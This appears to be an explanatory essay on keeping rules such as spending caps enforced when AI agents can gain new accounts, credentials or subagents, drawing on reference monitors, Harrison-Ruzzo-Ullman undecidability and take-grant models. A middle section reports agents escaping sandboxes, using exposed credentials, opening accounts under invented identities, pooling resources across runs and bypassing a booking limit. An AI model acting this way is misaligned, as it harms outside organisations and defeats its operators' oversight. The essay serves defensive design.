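# Keeping action invariants enforced when AI agents can acquire new capabilities

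## What is an action invariant, and what must hold for it to be enforced?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions to complete a task and ordinary software carries them out. The model by itself only produces text. Some of that text asks a program to do something, such as pay an 80-dollar invoice, and this kind of request is called a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The harness also keeps the agent's memory and can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. With the right tools, an agent can buy goods, delete files, write to customers or rent servers, and its operators will usually want to forbid some of these actions.

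An outside service carries out a tool call because the call comes with a credential, a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of the right to act. The credential is tied to a principal, the person, organisation or program to which a system assigns permissions and responsibility. Much of this vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which calls the principal the unit of accountability. The principal is usually easy to identify when the user is human. But an agent that orders printer paper may act on one employee's request, with the company's bank credential, under its own identity. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes the principals in agent systems as composite and delegated.

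The word "capability" has two senses. In everyday talk about AI, a model's capabilities are what it can work out or do, and "ability" is the safer word for that. In computer security, a capability is an object that a program holds. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" whose presentation proves that the holder may access whatever the ticket names. An agent gains ability when its operator swaps in a stronger model, though its tickets may stay the same. It can also acquire a new ticket, or a new bank account, during a task without any change in ability.

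Suppose a small company runs an AI agent that reads purchase requests from staff, compares offers and places orders. The company allows the agent to spend no more than 500 dollars a day and to buy only from suppliers on a fixed list.

### Rules on actions and promises about results

Both limits are action invariants. An action invariant is a rule that must hold for every action an agent takes, whatever the rest of the world does. Formally, it is a predicate I(h, a), a yes-or-no function of the history h of actions already carried out and the next action a. A run of the agent respects the invariant if the predicate is true at every step. For the cap, I(h, a) is true when today's payments in h plus the amount of a total at most 500 dollars. For the supplier rule, I(h, a) is true when the payee of a is on the list, regardless of h. The definition includes history because actions that are harmless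 individually can be harmful together. For example, six payments of 90 dollars in one day exceed the cap, even if each looks like an ordinary purchase of office supplies.

An outcome guarantee is a promise about the results of the agent's actions, such as "the company will have enough paper by Friday" or "the agent's purchases will save money". Most of what people want from an agent has this form, but a program that watches the agent and blocks some of its actions can enforce very little of it.

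*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a mechanism can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Because the mechanism has no access to future steps, it can enforce only safety properties. A violation of a safety property must occur at some finite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Access control is a safety property, but a guarantee that nobody is denied a resource forever is not, since any wait, however long, might still end with access. One of the paper's opening examples is an electronic commerce policy that prohibits runs in which a customer pays and the seller does not provide the service. A monitor on the customer's payments can only withhold the money; it can't make the seller provide the service after payment.

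*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) refined the analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The rule "No login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable, because the monitor controls logins and needs only to observe failures and the clock. The rule "A delivery must follow every request within three time units" is not enforceable, because when the time runs out there is no action left to block. The paper also places changes of role or permission among the events that most monitors can observe but not prevent. A monitor may therefore be unable to stop an AI agent from gaining a new permission, and can then only take the change into account when it decides on the actions it does control.

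Action invariants are appealing because enforcing them requires no predictions. Keeping an agent's spending under 500 dollars only requires adding up its purchases, whereas guaranteeing the company good prices would require a model of how suppliers respond to a machine that buys from them every week. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that schedule machinery maintenance, does rely on a model. It admits a value only if the value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. Such a check can catch mistakes that no rule about tools and permissions would catch, and the two kinds can run side by side. Unlike a spending total, though, it is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

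An agent can also cause harm without breaking an invariant. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that sits outside the model and checks an agent that manages files. In 1,350 sandbox trials, the system removed no file outside the scope of the agent's authorisation token. Some trials tested what security engineers call a "deputy" problem, where a program with valid authority misuses it on someone else's behalf. In 31 of 42 such trials, deletions inside the scope went through. The paper describes the absence of out-of-scope deletions as a correctness result, not an estimate of robustness, which is right because the checks are deterministic. Similarly, the purchasing agent could spend 500 dollars every day on toner that nobody asked for, from an approved supplier, without breaking either of its rules.

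Since I(h, a) is a function of actions, someone must first define what counts as an action and through which channels the agent can act. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, observes that classical enforcement relies on a formal policy language and, typically, on a well-defined vocabulary of actions such as system calls. Such a vocabulary is harder to define for agents, because they combine tools as they go, visit arbitrary web addresses and issue sequences of operations of any length. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but one command on the pre-approved list could also send data out. The paper classifies this as excessive privilege and uncontrolled information flow, but it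 is also a clear case of a channel missing from the list of ways the agent can act.

An outcome guarantee would have no such gap. "The company loses no more than 500 dollars a day" covers every channel, including those nobody has thought of, but no program can enforce it.

### The reference monitor

The standard design for enforcing rules on actions dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the planners had to assume that one of the users was malicious, had legitimate access and could write and run his own programs. An AI agent with a shell and a few credentials has much the same access and abilities, whether or not anyone suspects it of malice.

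Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the system has authorised. The report sets three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough that its builders can be sure their analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it meets the first two requirements.

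Anderson argues that if the system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The report applies this to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify. The purchasing company's accounting package may be in the same position, if it can pay a bill without the monitor checking the payment and the agent can send it bills.

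Testing cannot establish that a system is secure. The Air Force had hired "tiger teams" to try to break into systems, and every known team had succeeded. According to the report, if a team had failed, the only conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned this thinking into a list of design principles three years later. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They conclude that the rule also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when normal checks may be off, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If a program stores the result of a check to save time, it must update that result whenever authority changes. Otherwise, a monitor that stored its approval of a supplier in March will keep allowing payments after the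 company removes the supplier from its approved list in June.

Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Least privilege bounds the damage if mediation fails to enforce a limit. If the monitor fails, an agent whose credential opens only one account containing 2,000 dollars can lose at most that amount, while an agent with the finance department's master credential can lose all the company's money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates the principle for agents and adds that the scope of access should follow the current task, and that any escalation should require explicit authorisation instead of being covered by broad permissions granted at deployment.

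A related principle in the 1975 paper, fail-safe defaults, explains why the company lists permitted suppliers rather than banned ones. If a clerk forgets to enter a good supplier, the monitor refuses an order and someone complains within the hour. With a list of banned suppliers, a forgotten entry would let payments through, perhaps unnoticed for months.

The trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure would break the guarantee. "Trusted" means that security depends on them, whether or not they are reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor as trusted. It excludes the model, makes no assumption about its behaviour, and treats it as a possible attacker of the trusted components. For the purchasing agent, the trusted base includes the program that checks payments, the database with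 the day's total, the clock that determines when a day ends, and the people who may edit the rules. It also includes the directory that translates supplier names into account numbers, because the list names suppliers but banks pay account numbers. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy language for agents, with machine-verified proofs for its checking core, and warns that a compromised directory can return a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule.

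*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues against relying on training alone to make a model respect the limit. Harmful text is harmful in itself, but an action does harm by exceeding what the user granted, and the grant does not appear in the text that the model reads. The paper writes auth(a) for the authority an action exercises and A for the authority the user granted, and the action is over-privileged when auth(a) is not contained in A. It cites earlier work in which undefended frontier models kept to the least necessary privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15 per cent of requests, with no attacker involved. The argument is too strong as it stands, because a company can write "500 dollars a day" into the prompt and a good model will mostly comply. However, the prompt cannot guarantee compliance, so it gives no basis for a proof.

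### The spending cap and its proof

The purchasing agent's monitor stores the date and the total recorded for that date. The total resets to zero at midnight. For each payment, the monitor does the following.

1. It receives the request, which names a payee and an amount. If the payee is not on the list, or the amount is not positive, it refuses.
2. It adds the amount to the day's total. If the sum exceeds 500 dollars, it refuses.
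3. It records the sum as the new total, in one indivisible step with the comparison.
4. It releases the payment.

Say the agent has spent 420 dollars by noon. A request for 100 would bring the total to 520, so the monitor refuses it. A request for 80 goes through, and after that the agent can't buy anything until tomorrow. The test for a positive amount is needed because a negative payment would otherwise lower the total and make room for more spending.

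Step 3 must be indivisible because agents and their subagents can send requests at the same time. Suppose two requests for 300 dollars arrive when the day's total is zero. If the monitor checks both against that total before recording either, it approves both, and 600 dollars leave the account. In its review of controls on agents' actions, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the remedy as an atomic boundary, with no gap between checking the state and applying the effect.

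The monitor has to decide before a payment to an outside party is sent, because the payment can't be reversed afterward, as *Kairos* (2026) notes of outside effects generally. It also has to record the payment before releasing it, in case the system crashes between the two steps. After such a crash, the total is too high and the company loses a purchase. In the opposite order, a crash would leave the total too low, and the cap would no longer hold. *Agenra* likewise counts an admitted attempt against the quota even if its outcome is unknown, and rolls nothing back.

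*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the general form of such a monitor as an initial state, a function that decides on each tool call and may change the state when it does, and a function that updates the state after the agent's steps. The purchasing example relies almost entirely on the decision function. The update function is useful for other rules, such as revoking a tool after the agent has read untrusted material.

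We prove that the cap holds by induction over the payments of one day. Let x₁, x₂, … be the amounts the monitor accepts, in the order it records them, and let sₙ be the recorded total after n payments. We claim that, for every n, sₙ = x₁ + … + xₙ and sₙ ≤ 500.

At the start of the day, s₀ is zero, so the claim is true. Suppose it is true after n payments and a new request arrives. If the monitor refuses the request, the total doesn't change. If it accepts an amount xₙ₊₁, it has checked that sₙ + xₙ₊₁ is at most 500, and this sum becomes sₙ₊₁. No other request can change the total between the check and the recording, because the monitor does both in one step. So the claim is true after n + 1 payments, and therefore after any number. Since the monitor releases only payments it has recorded, the payments it releases against one day's total never add up to more than 500 dollars.

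The argument does not depend on the model, its training or its aims, or on what suppliers charge, so it holds equally for a far more able model in the same harness. The proof establishes only the rule as worded. "Day" means the day on which spending is recorded, so the agent may spend 500 dollars just before midnight and another 500 just after. A company that wants to prevent this should write its rule to cover any 24-hour period.

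Simple rules can also be combined. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so the company could leave the cap to its bank and the supplier list to its own software. A stricter rule also enforces every looser rule it implies. A cap of 300 dollars guarantees the cap of 500, but it also refuses some purchases that the company would have been happy to make, and a cap of zero refuses them all.

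Some rules cannot be checked by arithmetic. *Kairos* argues that whether an effect is authorised often depends on where a piece of data came from and on intentions that no one can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only say yes or no must lean towards refusing honest work or letting attacks through. The cap avoids this problem because both numbers it needs are available and it does not check whether anyone wanted the purchase. *Agenra* states more generally that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

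### The three premises

The induction shows that the monitor releases at most 500 dollars a day. The company wants to know that the agent spends no more than that, which follows from the induction only with three premises.

Mediation requires every payment to pass through the monitor. If the agent can reach the company's account another way, such as with a card number stored in a browser, the recorded total is still correct for the payments the monitor sees, but it can't be relied on to show everything the agent has spent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to span several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tools and a filter on network traffic, provided that together they catch every relevant action before it takes effect. Deciding where to put those points is a separate design problem.

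Enforcement also requires tamper-resistance, meaning that the agent cannot alter the counter or the rule. The induction depends on this implicitly, because it takes the total at the start of each step to be the total at the end of the previous one, and the limit to stay at 500. The database is not the only thing that needs protection. An agent that can set the clock forward can get a new daily allowance as often as it likes. An agent that can change an amount after approval, on the way from the monitor to the bank, can exceed the limit without touching the counter, which is why *Agenra* requires protection for the dispatch path as well as the monitor.

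Coverage requires the cap to apply to every source of funds that the agent can use. Mediation does not guarantee this. Suppose the company opens a second account for the agent and routes its payments through the same monitor, which keeps a separate total for each account. Every payment passes the monitor, nobody has tampered with anything, and neither total exceeds 500 dollars. The agent can still spend 1,000 dollars in a day, because the rule limits each account's spending and not, as the company had thought, the agent's.

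Engineers can check mediation and tamper-resistance for the known payment routes when they build the system, and their findings hold until someone changes those routes or the software around them. Coverage can lapse even when nothing in the system changes. For example, if a supplier on the list offers thirty days' credit and the agent accepts, the company owes 3,000 dollars even though the monitor has recorded no payment.

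### Permission and authority

The credit example depends on the difference between permission and authority. A permission is an action that the access rules directly allow an agent to take. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with its permissions, directly or through others. The purchasing agent has permission to submit payments to the monitor and to send e-mail. If an office manager with a company card buys whatever the agent asks for by e-mail, the agent has authority over the card, even though no access rule links the two.

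A monitor checks permissions one request at a time. Coverage is a claim about the agent's authority, which includes what it could gain access to or get others to do, so checking its present permissions is not enough to establish coverage. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in a simpler setting. They wrote that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must ask whether he has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change the record of who may change that record, and so on. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding questions are whether it has another source of funds, can open one, or can get somebody else to pay.

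## How can an agent come to hold authority that its limits do not cover, and has this happened?

The purchasing agent's cap holds only as long as mediation, tamper-resistance and coverage do. While working, the agent may open a new account, find a credential that nobody meant it to have, start a subagent, or discover a gap in its sandbox. These acquisitions undermine different premises, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

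### A new account

A monitor that relies on banks' card spending limits totals each account separately, so it no longer limits the agent's combined spending once there is a second account. The agent can open that account itself. For example, if a supplier accepts only a certain brand of card, the agent may apply for one in the company's name.

Let k be the number of accounts and Sⱼ the day's payments from account j. The induction for the cap applies to each account separately and gives Sⱼ ≤ 500. Adding up the accounts gives

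S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ ≤ 500k.

The agent reaches this bound by using up every account, so the rule can't guarantee a lower one. The company can lose 5,000 dollars in a day with ten accounts and 20,000 dollars with forty. Without a limit on the number of accounts, k, the agent's spending is unbounded.

With a cap on the owner's funds, by contrast, the monitor keeps one total T of the money that leaves the company that day from any account, and accepts a payment x only if T + x ≤ 500. This limit does not depend on the number of accounts k, so the agent can spend no more with forty accounts than with one.

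The monitor doesn't need data from inside the new accounts if it counts each transfer into them as spending. A new account starts empty, so the agent can pay out only what someone has paid in, and T already includes any of that money that came from the company. If the agent moves 300 dollars into a new account, it has 200 left for the rest of the day, and the new account can pay out at most 300. Ten new accounts would have to share the same 500 dollars.

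The wording of the rule still matters. An agent that moves 500 dollars on Monday and 500 on Tuesday can make a single payment of 1,000 on Tuesday, although the company's funds have shrunk by only 500 a day. An overdraft lets the agent spend money that nobody paid in, so T must also include debts the agent runs up in the company's name. The cap does not cover money that never belonged to the company, such as a gift from a stranger. The company loses nothing when the agent spends such money, but the cap no longer limits what the agent can buy.

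WorkOS, which sells log-in and access-control software, offers services a way to let agents sign up by themselves. According to its *Agent Registration*, anonymous sign-up creates an identity with no user bound to it. A monitor that adds up spending by looking for accounts in the name of the company running the agent would miss such an account, but one that counts money as it leaves that company would still catch the spending.

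### A credential that nobody granted

People leave passwords and access keys in configuration files, browsers and shared folders, and sometimes on public web pages. Services usually accept a credential from whoever presents it. If the purchasing agent finds the finance director's card number in an old e-mail and pays a supplier with it, the monitor never receives a request, so mediation has failed.

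Here a cap on the owner's funds helps only if someone can enforce it at a point that the card payments pass through. The bank sees every payment from the company's accounts, so it could apply a limit, but it can't tell the agent's use of the card from the director's. A limit strict enough for the agent would also stop the director from booking a flight. The company's records would likewise show the director as the principal who made the purchase, even though the agent made it.

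A credential can also break the monitor's tamper-resistance. For example, if it gives write access to the database that stores the day's total, the agent can reset that total. If the credential belongs to a stranger who exposed it by mistake, the agent gains authority over the stranger's resources, which the company never wrote a rule for and the stranger never agreed to let the agent use.

### A subagent

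The harness can start subagents, and an engineer might reasonably give each one its own monitor with the same 500-dollar rule. Each monitor then works as the proof requires. But if the agent starts three subagents and each of them starts three more, the thirteen agents can together spend 6,500 dollars. Coverage has failed in the same way as with the accounts, because the rule limits each agent's spending and the company wanted to limit their total spending. The remedy is to have all the agents share one budget.

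The supplier rule still holds however many agents there are, because if each agent pays only suppliers on the list, all payments go to listed suppliers. The spending cap, however, depends on the history h, and a rule that depends on h holds for a group of agents only if h contains the whole group's actions. When each monitor records only its own agent's payments, no monitor has the history needed to enforce the cap.

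An agent could also start a helper outside the harness, for instance by renting a server and running another model there. The helper's payments would not pass through any monitor, so mediation would fail too. Agents can also combine what they have without sharing a parent. For example, two agents started by different employees can pool their budgets if they find a way to exchange messages.

### A flaw in the sandbox

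A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts what an agent's code can reach. Mediation often holds because the sandbox has a single exit and the monitor is placed there. A flaw that opens another exit lets the agent bypass the monitor.

A new account undermines the spending cap but not the supplier list. A flaw in the sandbox can undermine every rule, because they all depended on the same exit. If the monitor runs on machines that the agent can now reach, the agent may then be able to tamper with it. A configuration mistake has the same effect, except that the agent doesn't have to defeat anything because the second exit is already open.

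### Error, injected instructions and the pursuit of a task

An agent can take any of these routes by honest mistake. For example, an agent setting up billing for a new project may open an account as a routine step, without knowing that the company's cap applies per account.

Outsiders can also steer an agent to authority its limits do not cover, either by placing instructions where the agent will read them, which security engineers call prompt injection, or by breaking into the machine where it runs and instructing it directly. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes a case that year in which attackers used AI agents on victims' own machines to steal credentials. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in such warnings, but the case illustrates that anyone who can instruct an agent can use its authority.

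The third cause is the task itself. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it, which may involve a credential or an account it was never supposed to have. Gold's CNN report, *What went wrong*, quotes Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, as saying that AI models consider the consequences of their actions only if they are trained to. Gold also reports that every frontier model in a recent round of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat at least some of the time.

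### Skills for obtaining accounts and computers

AISI has measured some of the necessary skills in its work on self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. A model would need money, accounts and rented machines to do this unaided, so AISI's RepliBench benchmark includes tasks such as passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

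In April 2025, AISI reported results for seven frontier models. None could perform every component of self-replication, but the best one scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which exceeds 50 per cent when p is above about 0.067, or roughly one success in fifteen attempts. This lenient scoring suits the question of limits because an agent that fails to get an account can usually try again.

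By summer 2025 the scores had risen. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two newer models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping access to them.

This pattern is mildly reassuring about self-replication, since the later stages are the harder ones. It is less reassuring about a spending cap, because an agent that can open an account has already raised k from one to two, even if it can't copy itself anywhere.

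AISI cautioned that the tasks behind these figures are simplified versions of real ones, and it judged that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It added that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to do so unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute had no evidence at that point of models making such attempts spontaneously. A separate benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models in a controlled command-line environment and recorded 26 successes in 40 model-task pairings.

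All these measurements are more than a year old, and models have improved a good deal since. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for 2026 from tests by the research group Palisade Research. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts to deploy a copy of an openly available model, compared with about 6 per cent for Opus 4 in May 2025. Copying an openly available model is easier for an agent than copying itself, because it doesn't have to obtain its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), but the rest of the work is much the same.

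### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into computer systems escaped their isolated environment and ran code on dozens of servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The environment allowed one kind of outside connection, to a service that supplied software packages. Mediation failed because a previously unknown flaw in that service let the agents reach the internet. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that neither OpenAI nor the vendor had known of the flaw, so a check of the known exits would not have found it.

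The agents also used credentials they had not been granted. OpenAI later reported that they had entered four accounts on four other services with publicly exposed credentials. They used two of the accounts and only read the contents of the other two. One of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, according to a Reuters report relayed in Gulf News' *Experimental AI agent used exposed credentials to access additional online accounts*. In Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that the company's platform was not compromised and that the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet.

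OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the clearest evidence so far of agents combining their resources. Most of the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work, and pooled computing power across separate evaluations. A limit on any single run would not have covered what the group could do. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. This put tamper-resistance in doubt too, because isolation depends on the underlying machines.

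Difficult tasks seem to have contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would require more. The extra effort did not raise their scores.

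OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, although an internal team had noticed some of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation is therefore the main source for the weeks before and for the administrator access that followed.

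OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They could therefore reach the internet without defeating any barrier, and nothing mediated their access.

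One of the six runs resembles the case of the purchasing agent. The model tried several ways to get money for something it needed, all of which failed, and then opened accounts with free services. It had reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That reasonably describes how the connection came to be open, but in the four runs that affected one of the other organisations, an older model recognised that the target was real and carried on anyway.

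AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. The failure was that no rule limited what else they could do with a connection meant for downloading tools. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

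An agent in the exercise invented identities and opened accounts under them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, and AISI confirms that later agents did. A monitor therefore needs the history of earlier groups of agents as well as the current one. If it started each run with an empty record, it would miss an account that an agent inherited from the previous run.

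The most recent case involves an agent outside the large laboratories. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes a bulk retrieval of sales and support records to an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. An internal WorkOS tool was reachable from the internet, accepted a weak credential and had no rate limit. The agent first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. The researcher came forward after the company's first announcement, and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs.

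### How far the record reaches

All four cases began in cybersecurity tests, where breaking into systems was the agent's assignment or close to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also switched off filters that the companies apply to models in public use, to measure the models' full capabilities. An agent that orders toner has a different task and usually more safeguards. The incidents therefore show that agents have taken these routes against real organisations, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would.

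The frequency of these incidents varied widely between settings. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, while AISI's ten are about one in twelve. Anthropic's figure covers a large collection of evaluations in which a model could have obtained internet access. AISI's comes from one exercise in which the internet was open by design and the task was misconfigured in some runs. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Neither figure is a rate for agents in general. After the first two disclosures, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concluded that they did not establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical. The two later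 disclosures make a pattern in testing more plausible but add little evidence about ordinary use.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both companies are judging their own products. OpenAI's claim is weaker, because detecting an action does not necessarily stop it.

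One smaller case comes from everyday use. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a user's agent had got around a gym's booking limit. The security company Aikido then re-created the situation in an artificial environment, where Claude Opus 4.6 bypassed the limit in 9 of 10 runs, as The Hacker News reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). Ten runs is a small sample, but the failed condition is familiar. Only the software on the customer's side checked the limit, and the gym's server accepted any booking it received. An agent working on the customer's side could therefore make bookings with no check outside its control.

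No agent in these cases got past a monitor that met Anderson's three requirements. AISI and Anthropic had left the internet open, whether on purpose or by mistake, WorkOS had a tool with a weak credential on the public internet, and the gym had no check on its server. OpenAI did have a barrier, and its agents got through it. Engineers can check Anderson's third requirement before any breach by asking whether every component of the barrier is small enough to analyse completely. The claim would be empty if a monitor were judged unsound only because it had been breached. OpenAI let its sandboxes connect to a package service that had internet access, which made the service part of the trusted computing base. A general-purpose commercial product like that would have been very hard to verify.

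## Can it be known in advance what authority an agent could reach?

Before the purchasing agent starts work, the company wants to know whether the agent could ever obtain a second source of funds. In Saltzer and Schroeder's questions about O'Hara, each answer about who may change the access rules raises another question about who may change that permission. A year after their paper, three computer scientists examined whether an algorithm could always answer questions like the company's.

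### The access matrix and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a system's access rules with a table called the access matrix. It has a row for every subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one program may have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the purchasing company's matrix might look like this:

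| | Payment key | Order file | Subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | own, use | read | – |
| Agent | – | own, read, write | own |
| Subagent | use | read | – |

The subagent may use the payment key, and the agent that started it may not.

Commands change the matrix by testing whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carrying out a fixed series of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, the command "if x owns key k, enter *use* in the cell for y and k" lets the owner of a key share it with anyone. Commands contain no loops or branches, because the paper's model was meant to cover protection, not general computation.

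A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks are not always bad, since any useful system lets people share things. The paper therefore advises deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. The finance director can give the payment key to anyone, so a matrix that included her row would be trivially unsafe for that key.

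Safety in this sense covers every sequence the rules allow, so it doesn't depend on the agent's ability. A stronger replacement model might quickly find a sequence that leads to the key, even if the weaker model never did.

### Why no general algorithm exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. They did this by building a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol in its place, moves one cell left or right and enters a new state. By a classic result, no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

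The construction works as follows.

1. Each cell of the tape that the machine has visited becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. The chain of ownership keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself.
3. The subject under the head has one more right over itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
4. Each move becomes a command. Say the machine, in state q, reads X, writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The command checks that a subject s owns its neighbour s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It deletes those two rights, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself.
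5. If the head moves past the last subject, the command creates a new one.

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system.

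The commands in this proof create subjects and pass on rights depending on which rights are already present. A harness that lets agents start subagents and share credentials with them allows the same kinds of operations, but that alone doesn't make its safety question undecidable.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people have proved many useful grammars unambiguous. But writing a separate algorithm for each protection system won't always work. Harrison and colleagues simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine, to construct a single protection system for which no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary starting matrix is safe.

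### Restrictions that make the question decidable

Real computers can hold only a finite number of objects, so safety is decidable in principle. However, even without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so any algorithm probably needs exponential time in the worst case.

Safety is also decidable if each command carries out only one operation. If a leak is possible, one can occur within a bounded number of steps, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected part of the original analysis of how hard this case is, because that analysis had wrongly treated deletions as irrelevant. The restriction is too severe for practical use, though, because a program could not create a file and become its owner in the same command.

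According to the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014), safety remains undecidable even when rights and objects can't be deleted, but becomes decidable if each command also tests only one condition. A company therefore can't make its agents' authority predictable just by keeping a permanent record of every right it grants.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, approached the problem from the other end, with one particular set of rules for which the question is easy. The result is known as the take-grant model. It draws the access matrix as a graph, with an arrow from x to y labelled with the rights that x has over y. Two of these rights, t for "take" and g for "grant", control how other rights spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, which only subjects can apply:

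- **Take.** If x has t over y, x can copy any right that y has over something else.
- **Grant.** If x has g over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
- **Create.** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** x can give up rights that it has.

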